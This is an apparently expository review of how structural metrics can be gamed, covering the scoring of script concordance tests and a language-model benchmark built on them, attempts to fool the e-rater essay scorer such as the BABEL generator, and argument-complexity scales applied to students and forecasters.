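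The validation of Revised-IDEA lacked this kind of evidence, but something other than growing skill could explain the result. Older students may be more used to the five-point scale. Panels are also made up of senior doctors, sometimes the students' own teachers, and trainees who pick up their teachers' habits will agree with them more, whether or not the habits are good.

The purely structural metrics show no such rise. On the radiation oncology test, students chose −2 or +2 for 22% of their answers, residents for 23% and the panel for 24%. The share of zeros did not rise or fall steadily with experience. The more experienced groups must therefore have scored higher because of which ratings they gave to which findings, not because they used the scale more boldly or more cautiously overall.

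Reaction times offer some support for the theory of scripts. In a computer-based study that Lubarsky and colleagues describe, people responded faster to findings that were highly typical of a disease or irreconcilable with it than to findings that were only atypical. That would make sense if they were comparing each finding with a stored picture of the disease, though other theories of memory might predict the same result.

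### The advantage of the middle

The most serious criticism concerns the scoring rule. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) reviewed the published studies and reanalyzed the scores from one earlier test. They found that ratings near the middle of the scale earn more points on average than ratings at its ends.

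When most experts choose +1, a few usually choose 0 and a few choose +2. When most choose −1, the rest split between 0 and −2. A rating of 0 therefore earns partial credit on both kinds of question, while +2 and −2 each earn it on only one. As a result, a person who avoids extreme ratings will score higher than an equally knowledgeable person who uses them freely.

In the reanalysis, examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who took the test properly.

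Lineberry and colleagues also object that partial credit makes the scoring key logically inconsistent. In an extreme case, if five of ten experts choose −1 and five choose +1, both answers earn full credit although they contradict each other, and the compromise of 0 earns nothing.

Another objection is that researchers had mostly reported Cronbach's alpha as their measure of reliability and had generally ignored how much scores would change with a different panel or if the same people retook the test. This is a large omission because the panel's answers are the answer key. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend the usual scoring method.

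Supporters of the test had some grounds for doubting how far these results generalize. Lubarsky and colleagues point out that the reanalysis used a single test with a panel of eight, about half the recommended size. Others reply that panels are less likely to disagree if the cases are simple. In a follow-up letter, *Script concordance tests* (2014), the critics Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage maintained that "strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence".

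### Guessing and answering 0 throughout

Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the check on three published tests, each with a panel of at least 15. They calculated the score for answering 0 to every question, and simulated 100 examinees who guessed at random. The last column gives a common pass mark, two standard deviations below the real examinees' average score.

| Test | Real examinees | All 0 | Random guessing | Pass mark |
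|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 | 39.9 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 | 50.3 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 | 53.3 |

Random guessing fails all three tests, but answering 0 to every question passes two of them without any medical knowledge. In radiation oncology, answering 0 scores slightly higher than the average student.

This only partly replicates the earlier finding, although Lubarsky and colleagues say that it does replicate it. The examinee who always answered 0 did worse than the average real examinee on all three tests, whereas the same strategy beat most examinees in the reanalysis by Lineberry and colleagues. The larger panels may explain some of the difference.

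Real test takers did not appear to use the strategy. They chose 0 for 21–31% of their answers, about as often as the experts did. Lubarsky and colleagues still call the result a significant threat to the test's validity, but one that careful test construction can reduce. Questions on which 0 was the panel's most common answer made up 24% of the radiation oncology test. When they removed enough of these to bring the share below 7%, the strategy no longer earned a passing score, and Cronbach's alpha dropped only from 0.90 to 0.87. They generally advise keeping such questions under 10%, a limit that would not quite have been low enough to stop the strategy on this test.

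Lubarsky and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy has a drawback. Recognizing that a finding doesn't matter is a clinical skill, and a test with hardly any zeros in its key can't measure it.

In *The script concordance test*, a commentary published alongside the study, Custers (2018) worries more about partial gaming. Few people would answer 0 to every question, but a student might well answer 0 whenever they don't know. A student who earned 75% on the half of the radiation oncology test they understood and guessed the rest would score about 55%. If they answered 0 instead of guessing, and 0 earned as much credit on those questions as on the others, they would score about 64% and move from below average to above it.

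Custers also doubts that the remedy would last, because students who noticed that 0 was rarely the best answer could game the test another way, by avoiding 0.

An answer of 0 can also conflict with probability theory. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a heart attack at 50%, of a pulmonary embolism at 30%, and of everything else at 20%. A scan then rules out the embolism. Although the scan provides no direct evidence about the heart, the remaining chances must add up to 100%, so the chance of a heart attack rises to 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%. If the panel considered only the heart and chose 0, a test taker who also accounted for the embolism would lose credit despite reasoning better.

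Custers thinks the most pressing problem, though, is that answers are scored by their popularity among the experts. The experts never have to explain their ratings, so students who side with a minority can't find out why they lost credit, and the minority may have been right. Custers would therefore use the test only as a classroom exercise, in which students compare their intuitions with those of experienced doctors, and not to decide who passes. Lubarsky and colleagues want more research on how people choose their ratings, including studies that ask them to justify each one.

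### The reasons students give

For *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020), 209 Australian medical students taking online practice tests wrote down their reasoning for each question and then chose a rating. Wan compared their reasons with the panel's.

Answers that earned credit almost always rested on sound reasoning. The reasons agreed with the experts' in 1,673 of the 1,679 answers that earned full credit (99.6%) and in 696 of the 700 that earned partial credit (99.4%). Of the 315 answers that earned no credit, 312 rested on faulty reasoning.

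Figures this high deserve some suspicion. Only one person coded the reasons, so inter-rater reliability could not be measured. The coding scheme also combined the soundness of the reasoning with the answer's score. A coder who knows that an answer matched the panel's may read a vague explanation generously, which is a form of answer leakage. Using a second coder who saw only the explanations could have tested for this.

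The conditions also made gaming unlikely, because the tests were voluntary practice and students had to give a reason before they could choose a rating. Wan and colleagues had already changed or dropped questions on which the panel's answers were inconsistent. Their results don't show how students would behave in an examination that requires only ratings. An earlier study of pediatric trainees by Power and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind some credited answers and sound reasoning behind some answers that earned less than full credit.

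Partial credit raises a different problem, because sound reasoning was just as common behind answers that earned it as behind answers that earned full credit. In a scoring example from Wan and colleagues, seven of ten experts choose +2 and two choose +1, so a student who chooses +2 earns 1 and a student who chooses +1 earns 0.29. If both students reasoned equally well, the gap of 0.71 reflects how strongly they stated the same conclusion. Custers similarly argues that choosing between neighboring options is often a matter of gut feeling.

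The written reasons showed that one question was badly worded. It described a man with three days of pain in the upper abdomen and asked whether relief from antacids made an endoscopy more or less appropriate. The panel's most common answer was −2, because the procedure is invasive and is called for only if the patient has symptoms such as weight loss or responds poorly to medication. Some students assumed that the pain kept coming back, chose +1 or +2, and got no credit. Their scores alone would have made them look like poor reasoners. Wan and colleagues then rewrote the case to say that the man had never had such pain before.

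### Language models and extreme ratings

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues turned the format into a benchmark for language models. It has 750 questions from ten sets. Nine of the sets were previously unreleased, so their answers are less likely to have been in the models' training data. The researchers compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians.

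They first tested four models in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a preprint in which GPT-4o came top with 63.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.8%. The version published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 covers ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, gives these scores from it:

| Model | Trained to reason at length before answering | Score |
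|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Most of the reasoning models in the table did worse than GPT-4o, even though such models usually do better on medical benchmarks. But o3, also a reasoning model, had the highest score, so reasoning training doesn't always lower the score.

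McCoy and colleagues attribute the poor results to overconfidence. The models chose −2 or +2 too often, especially the reasoning models, and chose 0 too rarely. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, 30% of the questions presented an irrelevant finding, and the models treated it as significant about 90% of the time. They therefore made this error on roughly 27% of the benchmark.

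University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that some recent changes meant to improve models' reasoning had made the overconfidence worse. McCoy suggests that developers tune models to give confident, helpful answers, which backfires when the right response is to change nothing. Another plausible cause is that a model reasoning at length about a finding can nearly always think of a way it might matter. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

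The scoring rule probably makes the models look worse than they are. On the invented dissection question, a model that answers +2 is right about the direction but earns only 0.17, while a model that wrongly treats high blood pressure as irrelevant earns 0.5. Lineberry and colleagues identified the same bias against extreme ratings in human examinees.

The wording of the scale may matter too. In Lubarsky and colleagues' sample question, +2 means "certain or almost certain", but for Wan and colleagues it means "much more likely". A finding that raises the chance of a disease from 1% to 10% makes it much more likely but nowhere near certain. The same beliefs in a model could therefore call for +2 under one wording and +1 under the other.

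Merging −2 with −1 and +1 with +2 would help separate exaggeration from real mistakes. On the invented question, seven of the ten experts would be on the positive side, so the model that answered +2 would get full credit and the one that answered 0 would get 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. If the models caught up with physicians under this rule, their main fault would be exaggeration. Mistakes about irrelevant findings would still lower their scores. However, guessing scores higher with only three options, reaching 44–54% in the simulations by Lubarsky and colleagues.

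Researchers could also calculate the score for answering 0 to all 750 benchmark questions, which would show how much of each model's score requires any medical knowledge. Gemini's 52.1% is about what answering 0 throughout earned on the three human tests (51.7–53.2%), but the questions are different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Researchers could also tell a model never to choose −2 or +2. If its score rose as much as the human scores did in the reanalysis, the model would have gained by using the scale differently, not by getting better at medicine.

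Limiting the questions on which the panel prefers 0 to less than 7% would help keep people from gaming the test, but it would make the test worse for evaluating models. It would remove most of the questions with irrelevant findings, which provide the clearest evidence that these models overreact.

Published results for 2026 models are hard to find. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, warns that a system with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions may still do badly on McCoy's benchmark, but it cites only the benchmark's 2025 results. McCoy is working with colleagues at Harvard and Stanford on a larger set of medical tests that will include the script concordance questions, but in May 2026, ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* still listed that part as "coming soon". Much stronger models have since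 replaced the ten that McCoy and colleagues tested, and it is not yet known whether the new ones still overreact to irrelevant findings.

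## Automated essay scoring and essays written to fool it

Test-takers can raise their score by writing more on an essay test, especially one graded by computer, but not on a script concordance test, which involves no writing. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organization behind the GRE admission test for graduate schools, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. E-rater measures features of the text and combines them into a grade, without checking whether any claim in the essay is true. Researchers have been trying to fool it since at least 2001, which makes it a good case for studying how people can game a structural metric.

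### From features to a grade

Ellis Page, who pioneered essay scoring by computer in the 1960s, distinguished the qualities that readers care about from the measurable features that tend to accompany them. His program couldn't judge whether a writer had chosen the right word, but it could count uncommon words. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) compares such features to the books in a house. A large library suggests a well-read owner, but people can also buy books to give that impression.

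Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version of the program with ten features:

- four error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics (such as punctuation) and style
- organization, which measures how close the essay comes to a standard plan with an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion
- development, the average length of those parts
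- two measures of vocabulary, the rarity of the words and their average length
- two measures of how closely the essay's words match those in essays on the same question that people have already graded

To score organization, another program labels each passage as a thesis, main point, supporting idea and so on. It labels a passage as support if it looks like support, without checking whether the support is any good. A fourth main point adds nothing to the score.

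E-rater converts each feature to a standard scale, takes a weighted average, and adjusts the result to have the same average and spread as human grades. The weights usually come from a regression that finds which combination best predicts human grades on a sample of essays, though experts can also set them. Organization and development had the largest weights, and organization alone accounted for about a quarter of the total on average. The two measures of words specific to the question together accounted for 15%. Even these measures don't check whether the essay's claims are true, because "penicillin kills bacteria but not viruses" and "penicillin kills viruses but not bacteria" contain the same words.

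### How length raises a score

A simpler invented scorer shows what a weighted sum can do:

score = 3.5 + 0.7L + 0.3V + 0.3G

L is the essay's length, V its average word length and G its freedom from errors per word. Each is measured in standard deviations above or below the average essay. Suppose that essays average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 100:

| Essay | L | V | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
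| Average essay, 300 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| The same essay with every fact changed to a false one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| The same essay pasted in twice, 600 words | +3 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Concise essay with few errors, 200 words | −1 | 0 | +1 | 3.1 |

Pasting the essay in twice raises its score by 2.1 points, even though the average word and the rate of errors stay the same. A writer who is concise and accurate therefore loses more points for the essay's short length than she gains for its accuracy.

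E-rater V.2 doesn't use total length as a feature, and Attali and Burstein took care to choose features that depend little on it. Length still has some influence because the program avoids error rates of zero by adding 1 to each error count before dividing by the number of words. An essay with no errors therefore has a rate of 1 in 200 if it is 200 words long and 1 in 400 if it is 400 words long, so the longer essay does better on this measure.

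Organization and development can also together measure length. Perelman describes organization as the number of parts in the essay and development as the average length of a part. Their product is the total number of words, so a scorer that rewards both will reward length. The 2006 version limits this effect because the organization score stops rising after three main points, but a writer can still make each part longer.

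### Agreement with human readers

The main argument for e-rater is that its scores match human readers' scores about as well as the readers' scores match each other. Attali and Burstein tested it on more than 25,000 essays by school students and by people taking the GMAT, a business school admission test, or the TOEFL, a test of English. Two trained readers had graded each essay from 1 to 6. In nine of the ten groups of essays, e-rater's scores matched the second reader's at least as well as the first reader's did. The exception was a GMAT task that asks for a critique of an argument, where one would expect content to matter most.

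The two human readers did not agree very closely. Kappa between them was mostly in the 0.30s, although this form of kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. E-rater was as consistent as the average of two readers, and far cheaper. For nearly 2,000 students who had each written two essays, its grades for the two essays correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the readers' average.

Neither result shows that e-rater measures good writing. Attali and Burstein themselves point out that a program that measured only length could agree with readers almost as well as readers agree with one another, yet would clearly not be valid. They consider comparisons with other evidence of writing ability more useful. In one such comparison, e-rater's grades correlated somewhat less strongly than human grades with evidence from outside the test.

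A person and a program can also give the same grade for different reasons. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 finding that e-rater seems to overvalue organization and development compared with human raters, and occasionally undervalues content. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, argues that programs match human raters because testing organizations train the raters to score like programs, for example by telling them not to judge whether information is accurate.

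A scorer's agreement with human readers on ordinary essays is even weaker evidence of how it will handle essays written to exploit it. In a timed test, fluent writers usually produce more text, so length is a reasonable sign of skill, but not when a weak writer pads an essay on purpose. Such essays may also be too rare to change the overall agreement rate much. If a program comes within one point of human readers on 97% of ordinary essays but never on padded ones, and 1% of essays are padded, its overall rate is still about 96%.

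### Experts who tried to fool e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked specialists in writing, linguistics, testing and computing to write essays that e-rater would grade higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers then graded the same essays.

According to NCTE, the readers came within one point of one another 92% of the time, but e-rater came within one point of the readers only 65% of the time. The writers were trying to produce disagreement, so the 65% figure doesn't estimate e-rater's accuracy in a normal examination. But the readers agreed well on the same essays, so the figure isn't low just because the essays were hard to grade.

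Writers found it easier to trick e-rater into grading an essay too high than too low. Some essays got the top grade of 6 from e-rater and very low grades from human readers. Their writers had repeated whole paragraphs, or had used key phrases from the question while only agreeing with a statement they were supposed to analyze. E-rater also graded some good writing too low, in essays with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

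Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might give inaccurate grades if it alone scored an important test. ETS later changed the program to detect repetition of this kind and send those essays to human readers without an e-rater grade.

### BABEL

Perelman, who directed writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a more extreme test in 2014 with three undergraduates. Their program, the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, turns one to three keywords into a long, mostly grammatical essay that makes no sense. A typical sentence reads, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." The team designed it largely from ETS's published description of e-rater and finished it in four weeks.

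Perelman submitted BABEL essays to an ETS website where people could practice the GRE's two writing tasks. E-rater gave 38 of them grades between 4 and 6, and 16 of those got a 6. To make essays of nearly 1,000 words, Perelman generated two texts from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs. Fourteen of the 16 essays with the top grade had 950 to 999 words. This suggests that length helped, but Perelman's article, *BABEL Generator*, doesn't give the lengths of the other 22 essays, so it doesn't show how much. The article also reports that one more essay got a 0 and a warning that it was too long for e-rater to score accurately.

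ETS's own researchers confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, lowered many grades to 3 on three of the tasks. On a task that asks writers to compare two sources, the grades didn't change, and Perelman notes that almost all were 5s.

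### Measuring susceptibility to gaming

BABEL shows that nonsense can earn a high grade, but not how much a particular trick adds to an ordinary answer. Measuring that requires grading the same answer with and without the trick. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming*, an ETS patent, describe a procedure that scores a set of responses and then transforms each one. A simple measure of susceptibility is

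average score after the change − average score before it.

Suppose an automated scorer gives 200 answers an average of 1.8 points out of 3, and 2.2 after a program adds ten academic words to each. If human readers raise their grades by 0.1 for the same change, 0.3 points of the 0.4-point gain are undeserved. This is stronger evidence that the scorer gives too much credit for academic words than a correlation between those words and grades, because the writer and the original content stay the same.

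Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, applied this approach to three open-source programs that had done well in a competition to grade short answers. They tested the effect of making answers longer, copying words from the question and adding general academic vocabulary. According to Cahill and colleagues' summary, some of these simple tricks had significant effects, but susceptibility varied greatly between programs. No one could predict a program's susceptibility from its design alone, so each program needs its own test.

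In a 2014 experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater's grade stayed the same for 80–90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. The experiment is good evidence that a few memorized synonyms seldom help, but it didn't test what happens when a student also doubles the essay's length.

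### Detectors, second readers and content features

Cahill and colleagues trained a detector to separate BABEL essays from genuine ones using e-rater's features. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. It also raised few false alarms, flagging only 90 of 434,656 essays from real examinations, or about one in 4,800, according to the paper's breakdown by task. Human readers had given all but one of those 90 a grade of 1 or less, or had marked them as impossible to score.

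It also solves an easy problem, because BABEL uses so many rare words that its vocabulary scores hardly overlap with those of real students, and the test essays came from the same generator as the training essays. Perelman argues that no student could use BABEL in an examination. Students are more likely to inflate their essays and memorize rare words. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of nonsense and reasonable text may be harder to detect.

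Human readers can spot some of these habits. Perelman cites a batch of Brooklyn College placement essays in which students used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. A scorer that counts connectives could wrongly score this pattern as coherence.

Coaching may already affect real grades. On one GRE task, e-rater graded essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested coaching schools might be teaching students to memorize long passages. But e-rater also misses many errors with "a" and "the", which could produce the same gap without gaming. E-rater gave African American test takers lower grades than human readers did, so a gap between e-rater's grades and human grades can also reflect unfairness to a group.

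Another defense is to have a person grade every essay as well. Under the GRE rules that Perelman quoted in 2020, the final grade was the average of one reader's grade and e-rater's if the two closely agreed. Otherwise, a second person graded the essay, and the two human grades determined the result. This works best against extreme cheating, so modest padding can result in a higher grade than nonsense. Suppose readers would give an essay a 3, and the rules allow a difference of one point. If padding raises e-rater's grade to 4, the student gets 3.5. If nonsense raises it to 6, a second person grades the essay and the student gets 3.

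Having a person read every essay also gives up much of the saving that made automated scoring attractive. Sending only flagged essays to people is cheaper, but it depends on how well the flags pick out the essays that need a human reader. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some flags were more consistent than others at detecting essays that e-rater and people would grade differently. Human scoring has its own shortcomings, among which ETS lists drift in raters' standards, and ETS says that important tests therefore usually have more than one reader.

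A third defense is to measure more of the content. Cahill and colleagues used word associations learned from news articles to score how closely related each pair of content words in an essay is, then averaged the scores. On a task that asks for an opinion, genuine essays averaged 0.132 and BABEL essays 0.093, with very little overlap. On the task that asks for a comparison of two sources, genuine essays averaged 0.103 and BABEL essays 0.093, with considerable overlap. A cut-off strict enough to catch nearly all the BABEL essays on the second task would also flag many genuine ones.

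Another gap in the measure is that it ignores word order. If a student shuffled the sentences of a good essay, every pair of words would still be there and the score would be the same. Detecting this would require another feature, such as a measure of how each sentence follows from the one before.

### Language models as essay graders

A language model can take account of what an essay means, so it should be much less likely to give BABEL's gibberish a high score. It could still give higher scores for length, formal connectives or padding. Sunkavalli found that model judges' essay scores correlate moderately with human ones, but we can't infer from that how a judge would score an essay padded on purpose, just as we couldn't from e-rater's agreement with human readers.

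Crude repetition may not always fool an automated scorer, since GPT-4o-mini marked down a repetitive, self-contradictory reasoning trace even though its answer was right. A student who repeats each point in different words would be harder to catch.

The method of Higgins and Heilman would also work for these graders. Researchers could take essays that people have already graded and make four versions of each:

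- one with a formal connective at the start of every sentence
- one that repeats each point in different words
- one with an extra paragraph that is true but irrelevant
- one in which a central claim is now false

The first three changes should not raise the grade, and the fourth should lower it. Human readers would need to grade the altered essays too, since padding may also impress people. The researchers should have the model grade each version several times, because it can give the same essay different grades. They would also need to repeat the test for each new model or prompt.

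Students can also use language models to write essays, which makes detectors trained on gibberish less useful. Zu, Fauss and Li (2025), in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, note that many detectors of AI-written essays have high reported accuracy, but that the essays students submit may come from models other than those used to train the detector. Detectors therefore have to be retested on newly collected essays as models change. Even a perfect detector would only establish whether a model wrote the essay, and the grader would still have to judge whether the argument was sound.

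## Argument structure and complexity in students and forecasters

E-rater gives credit for a passage that looks like support, even if it doesn't support anything. Trained raters can examine more closely how the parts of an argument fit together, using one of several scales written by teachers and psychologists. Some of the best evidence on whether scores on these scales correlate with good judgment comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people explained their predictions before the outcomes were known.

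### One paragraph scored three ways

Suppose that a student in Canada writes this about the seasons:

> Summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun then. The Earth's orbit is an ellipse, so its distance from the Sun changes, and things get hotter near a heat source. This is probably the main reason. Some people say it's the Earth's tilt, but the tilt only makes the days longer, and that can't warm a whole continent.

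The student is wrong. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the Canadian winter. The Earth's tilt is the main cause of the seasons, because it makes summer days longer and puts the midday Sun higher in the sky, which concentrates its light on the ground.

Science teachers often score such arguments by Toulmin's parts, which TRACE also uses. The first sentence is the claim, the changing distance is the data, and the rule about heat sources is the warrant. "Probably" is a qualifier, and the last sentence is a rebuttal. In 2004, Erduran, Simon and Osborne used these parts to define five levels of argument in classroom discussions. At level 1, students only set one claim against another. Level 2 adds data, warrants or backing, and level 3 adds a weak rebuttal. Level 4 has a clear rebuttal, as in this example, and level 5 has more than one.

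The SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), which John Biggs and Kevin Collis published in 1982, also has five levels:

- prestructural: the answer misses the point
- unistructural: it makes one relevant point
- multistructural: it makes several points without connecting them
- relational: it connects them into a coherent whole
- extended abstract: it carries the idea over to new cases

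The student connects the orbit, the distance and the heat, so the paragraph is relational in form. At the next level, the student might have noticed the mistake, because if distance caused the seasons, Australia would also have summer in July.

Integrative complexity is a scale from political psychology. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003) define its two components in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*. Differentiation is recognizing more than one legitimate view or aspect of an issue, and integration is seeing how these are connected. A text scores 1 if it has neither, 3 if it clearly sets out at least two views, and 5 if it explicitly connects them. A text that only hints at the next stage scores 2, 4 or 6, and one that gives an overarching account of how the views interact scores 7. The student mentions the tilt but gives it little weight, so a score of 2 seems about right.

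The table compares the paragraph with two shorter answers:

| Answer | True | Toulmin level (1–5) | SOLO level | Integrative complexity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's paragraph | No | 4 | Relational | 2 |
| "Distance and tilt both cause summer. When we are close to the Sun but tilted away, they cancel out, and that gives us spring." | No | 2 | Relational | 5 |
| "Summer is hot because our half of the Earth tilts toward the Sun." | Yes | 2 | Unistructural | 1 |

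The true answer scores no higher than the false ones on any of the three scales. Integrative complexity suits this question least, because a student who knows that one explanation is right has no reason to treat two as legitimate.

### How well scorers agree

Coders of integrative complexity train for up to two weeks. They qualify once their scores match an expert's 85% of the time or correlate with the expert's at 0.85 (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992, *Conceptual/integrative complexity*). Meeting this demanding standard doesn't show how well qualified coders agree on new material.

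A writer's score also depends on the topic. When people wrote twice, their scores correlated in the 0.80s to 0.90s if the topics came from the same area, but in the 0.40s to 0.70s if they came from different areas. One essay is therefore a poor guide to how complex someone's reasoning generally is. In most studies that used short timed paragraphs, more than half of the scores were between 1 and 2, which makes it hard to tell writers apart.

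Toulmin's parts are hard to tell apart. One scorer might call the student's rule about heat sources a warrant, while another might call it data. The five levels avoid some of these disputes because they don't distinguish between data, warrants and backing, but scorers still have to decide whether a rebuttal is weak (level 3) or clear (level 4).

SOLO scores depend on more than structure, because scorers have to decide which points are relevant. A teacher who considers distance irrelevant to the seasons could call the student's paragraph prestructural, three levels below its score in the table. Two teachers could therefore agree on how the paragraph is built and still give it different levels.

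A language model can match human scorers on related work, at least under supervision. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper, had GPT-4o score school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a rubric, scored examples and human oversight, its kappa was 0.73 to 0.75. Without oversight and the context in the prompt, kappa fell to −0.05, no better than chance.

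### Good structure and correct science

Science educators have long known that a scorer can praise an argument's structure and miss an error in its science. *Assessment of the ways students generate arguments in science education* (Sampson and Clark, 2008) reviews the main scoring methods and compares how they treat structure, justification and content. Methods based on Toulmin's parts of an argument work in any subject because they don't assess content. Methods designed for one subject can check whether the science is right, but each topic needs a new one.

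The gap between structure and content can be large. In *Fostering Students' Knowledge and Argumentation Skills Through Dilemmas in Human Genetics* (2002), Zohar and Nemet studied ninth-grade students in Israel. Before a course on genetics and argument, about 90% of the students could put together a simple argument, so they would have passed if scored only on having a claim and a reason. Only about 16% used correct, specific biological knowledge.

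University students make similar mistakes. *Pre-service primary teachers' argumentation in socioscientific issues* (Pezaro, Wright and Gillies, 2014) examined arguments by 130 first-year students training to be primary school teachers. Some defended unscientific claims even though they were writing for a science course.

The structure of people's arguments is related to what they know, though. In *A Threshold Model of Content Knowledge Transfer for Socioscientific Argumentation* (2006), Sadler and Fowler interviewed 45 people about gene therapy and cloning. College students majoring in science gave more and better justifications than high school students or other college students, and often cited specific facts about genetics. The other two groups did about equally well. Sadler and Fowler suggest that more knowledge improves arguments only when it crosses certain thresholds. However, science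 majors also differ from other students in ways besides their knowledge of genetics, and 45 interviews can't separate these influences.

Knowing about a topic would help a student score well on structure, because she can't rebut an explanation she has never heard of or connect facts she doesn't have. A low structural score may mean that a student reasons badly, or only that she knows little about the topic. Scoring the same student on a familiar topic and an unfamiliar one would help distinguish these two explanations.

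The wording of the question also affects scores. Students support claims more readily than they criticize them, and more of them offer criticism when a question asks for it. Two classes with different worksheets could therefore score a level or two apart even if their students argue equally well.

### Complexity in the slavery debate

On questions that science cannot answer, more complex reasoning may not lead to better positions. In a 1994 study of American politicians before the Civil War, the psychologists Tetlock, Armor and Peterson found that moderates who opposed slavery but also wanted to preserve the Union showed more integrative complexity than radical abolitionists or supporters of slavery. Few people today would say the moderates had a better moral position than the abolitionists.

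Suedfeld and colleagues, including Tetlock, call complexity "normatively neutral", meaning it is unrelated to whether a decision is moral or correct. In their examples, Neville Chamberlain's statements at the time of the 1938 Munich conference were comparatively complex, while Winston Churchill's warnings about Nazi Germany were simple. Robert E. Lee, who led the main Confederate army, scored 4.60 around the battle of Antietam, far above the Union general he faced.

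These examples show that complex reasoning can serve a bad policy or a bad cause. But Suedfeld and colleagues chose them knowing how each case turned out, so they don't show that complexity is unrelated to good judgment on average. Someone else could list cases in which simple thinking led to disaster.

In the slavery debate, "right" can also mean morally right or factually right. The abolitionists were morally right that slavery had to end, while the moderates who reasoned in complex ways correctly predicted that demanding its end could lead to a terrible war. Complexity could help people forecast consequences without helping them judge which ones are worth accepting.

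Researchers also disagree about why the moderates scored higher. The moderates might have been more complex thinkers. Tetlock argues that people reason more complexly when two of their important values conflict, as opposition to slavery and loyalty to the Union did. Or the moderates might have been managing the impression they made, because a politician who needs support from several sides has good reason to acknowledge each side.

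Experiments support Tetlock's explanation. Students wrote more complex essays about values they saw as conflicting, such as a clean environment and economic growth, than about values they saw as compatible. In another experiment, moderate liberals reasoned most complexly when asked about paying higher taxes to help the poor, and moderate conservatives when asked about paying higher taxes for defense. This pattern is hard to explain if one group generally reasons more complexly than the other.

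The evidence on impression management is mixed. If politicians adjusted their complexity for an audience, their private papers should differ from their speeches. Suedfeld and colleagues count two studies that found such a difference and three that didn't. Even this comparison may be inconclusive, since a famous person may expect others to read their private papers one day.

### What accurate forecasters write

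Forecasting tournaments allow a fairer test because the questions have factual answers that become known later. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the reasons people gave for their predictions in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Programs scored each rationale for integrative complexity and for two varieties of it. Dialectical complexity comes from weighing conflicting views ("however"), and elaborative complexity comes from adding reasons for one view ("moreover").

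Another program estimated whether the forecaster had used a comparison class, a set of similar past events that suggests how often something happens. For example, suppose forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One who noted that its last such launch was in 2017 would be using a comparison class, but one who speculated that Kim Jong Un felt ignored would not.

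Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question can be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that then occurs, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the consensus forecast that day was 60%, its score is 0.16, and the forecaster beat it by 0.12. For the 2019 tournament, they averaged these differences over all of a person's questions. Comparing forecasters with the consensus corrects for difficulty, because the consensus also does well on easy questions. For the 2010–2015 tournament, they compared each forecaster with the others who answered the same question.

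These are the correlations between a forecaster's accuracy and the average features of their rationales:

| Feature | 2019 (485 forecasters) | 2010–2015 (1,948 yearly records) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Integrative complexity | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

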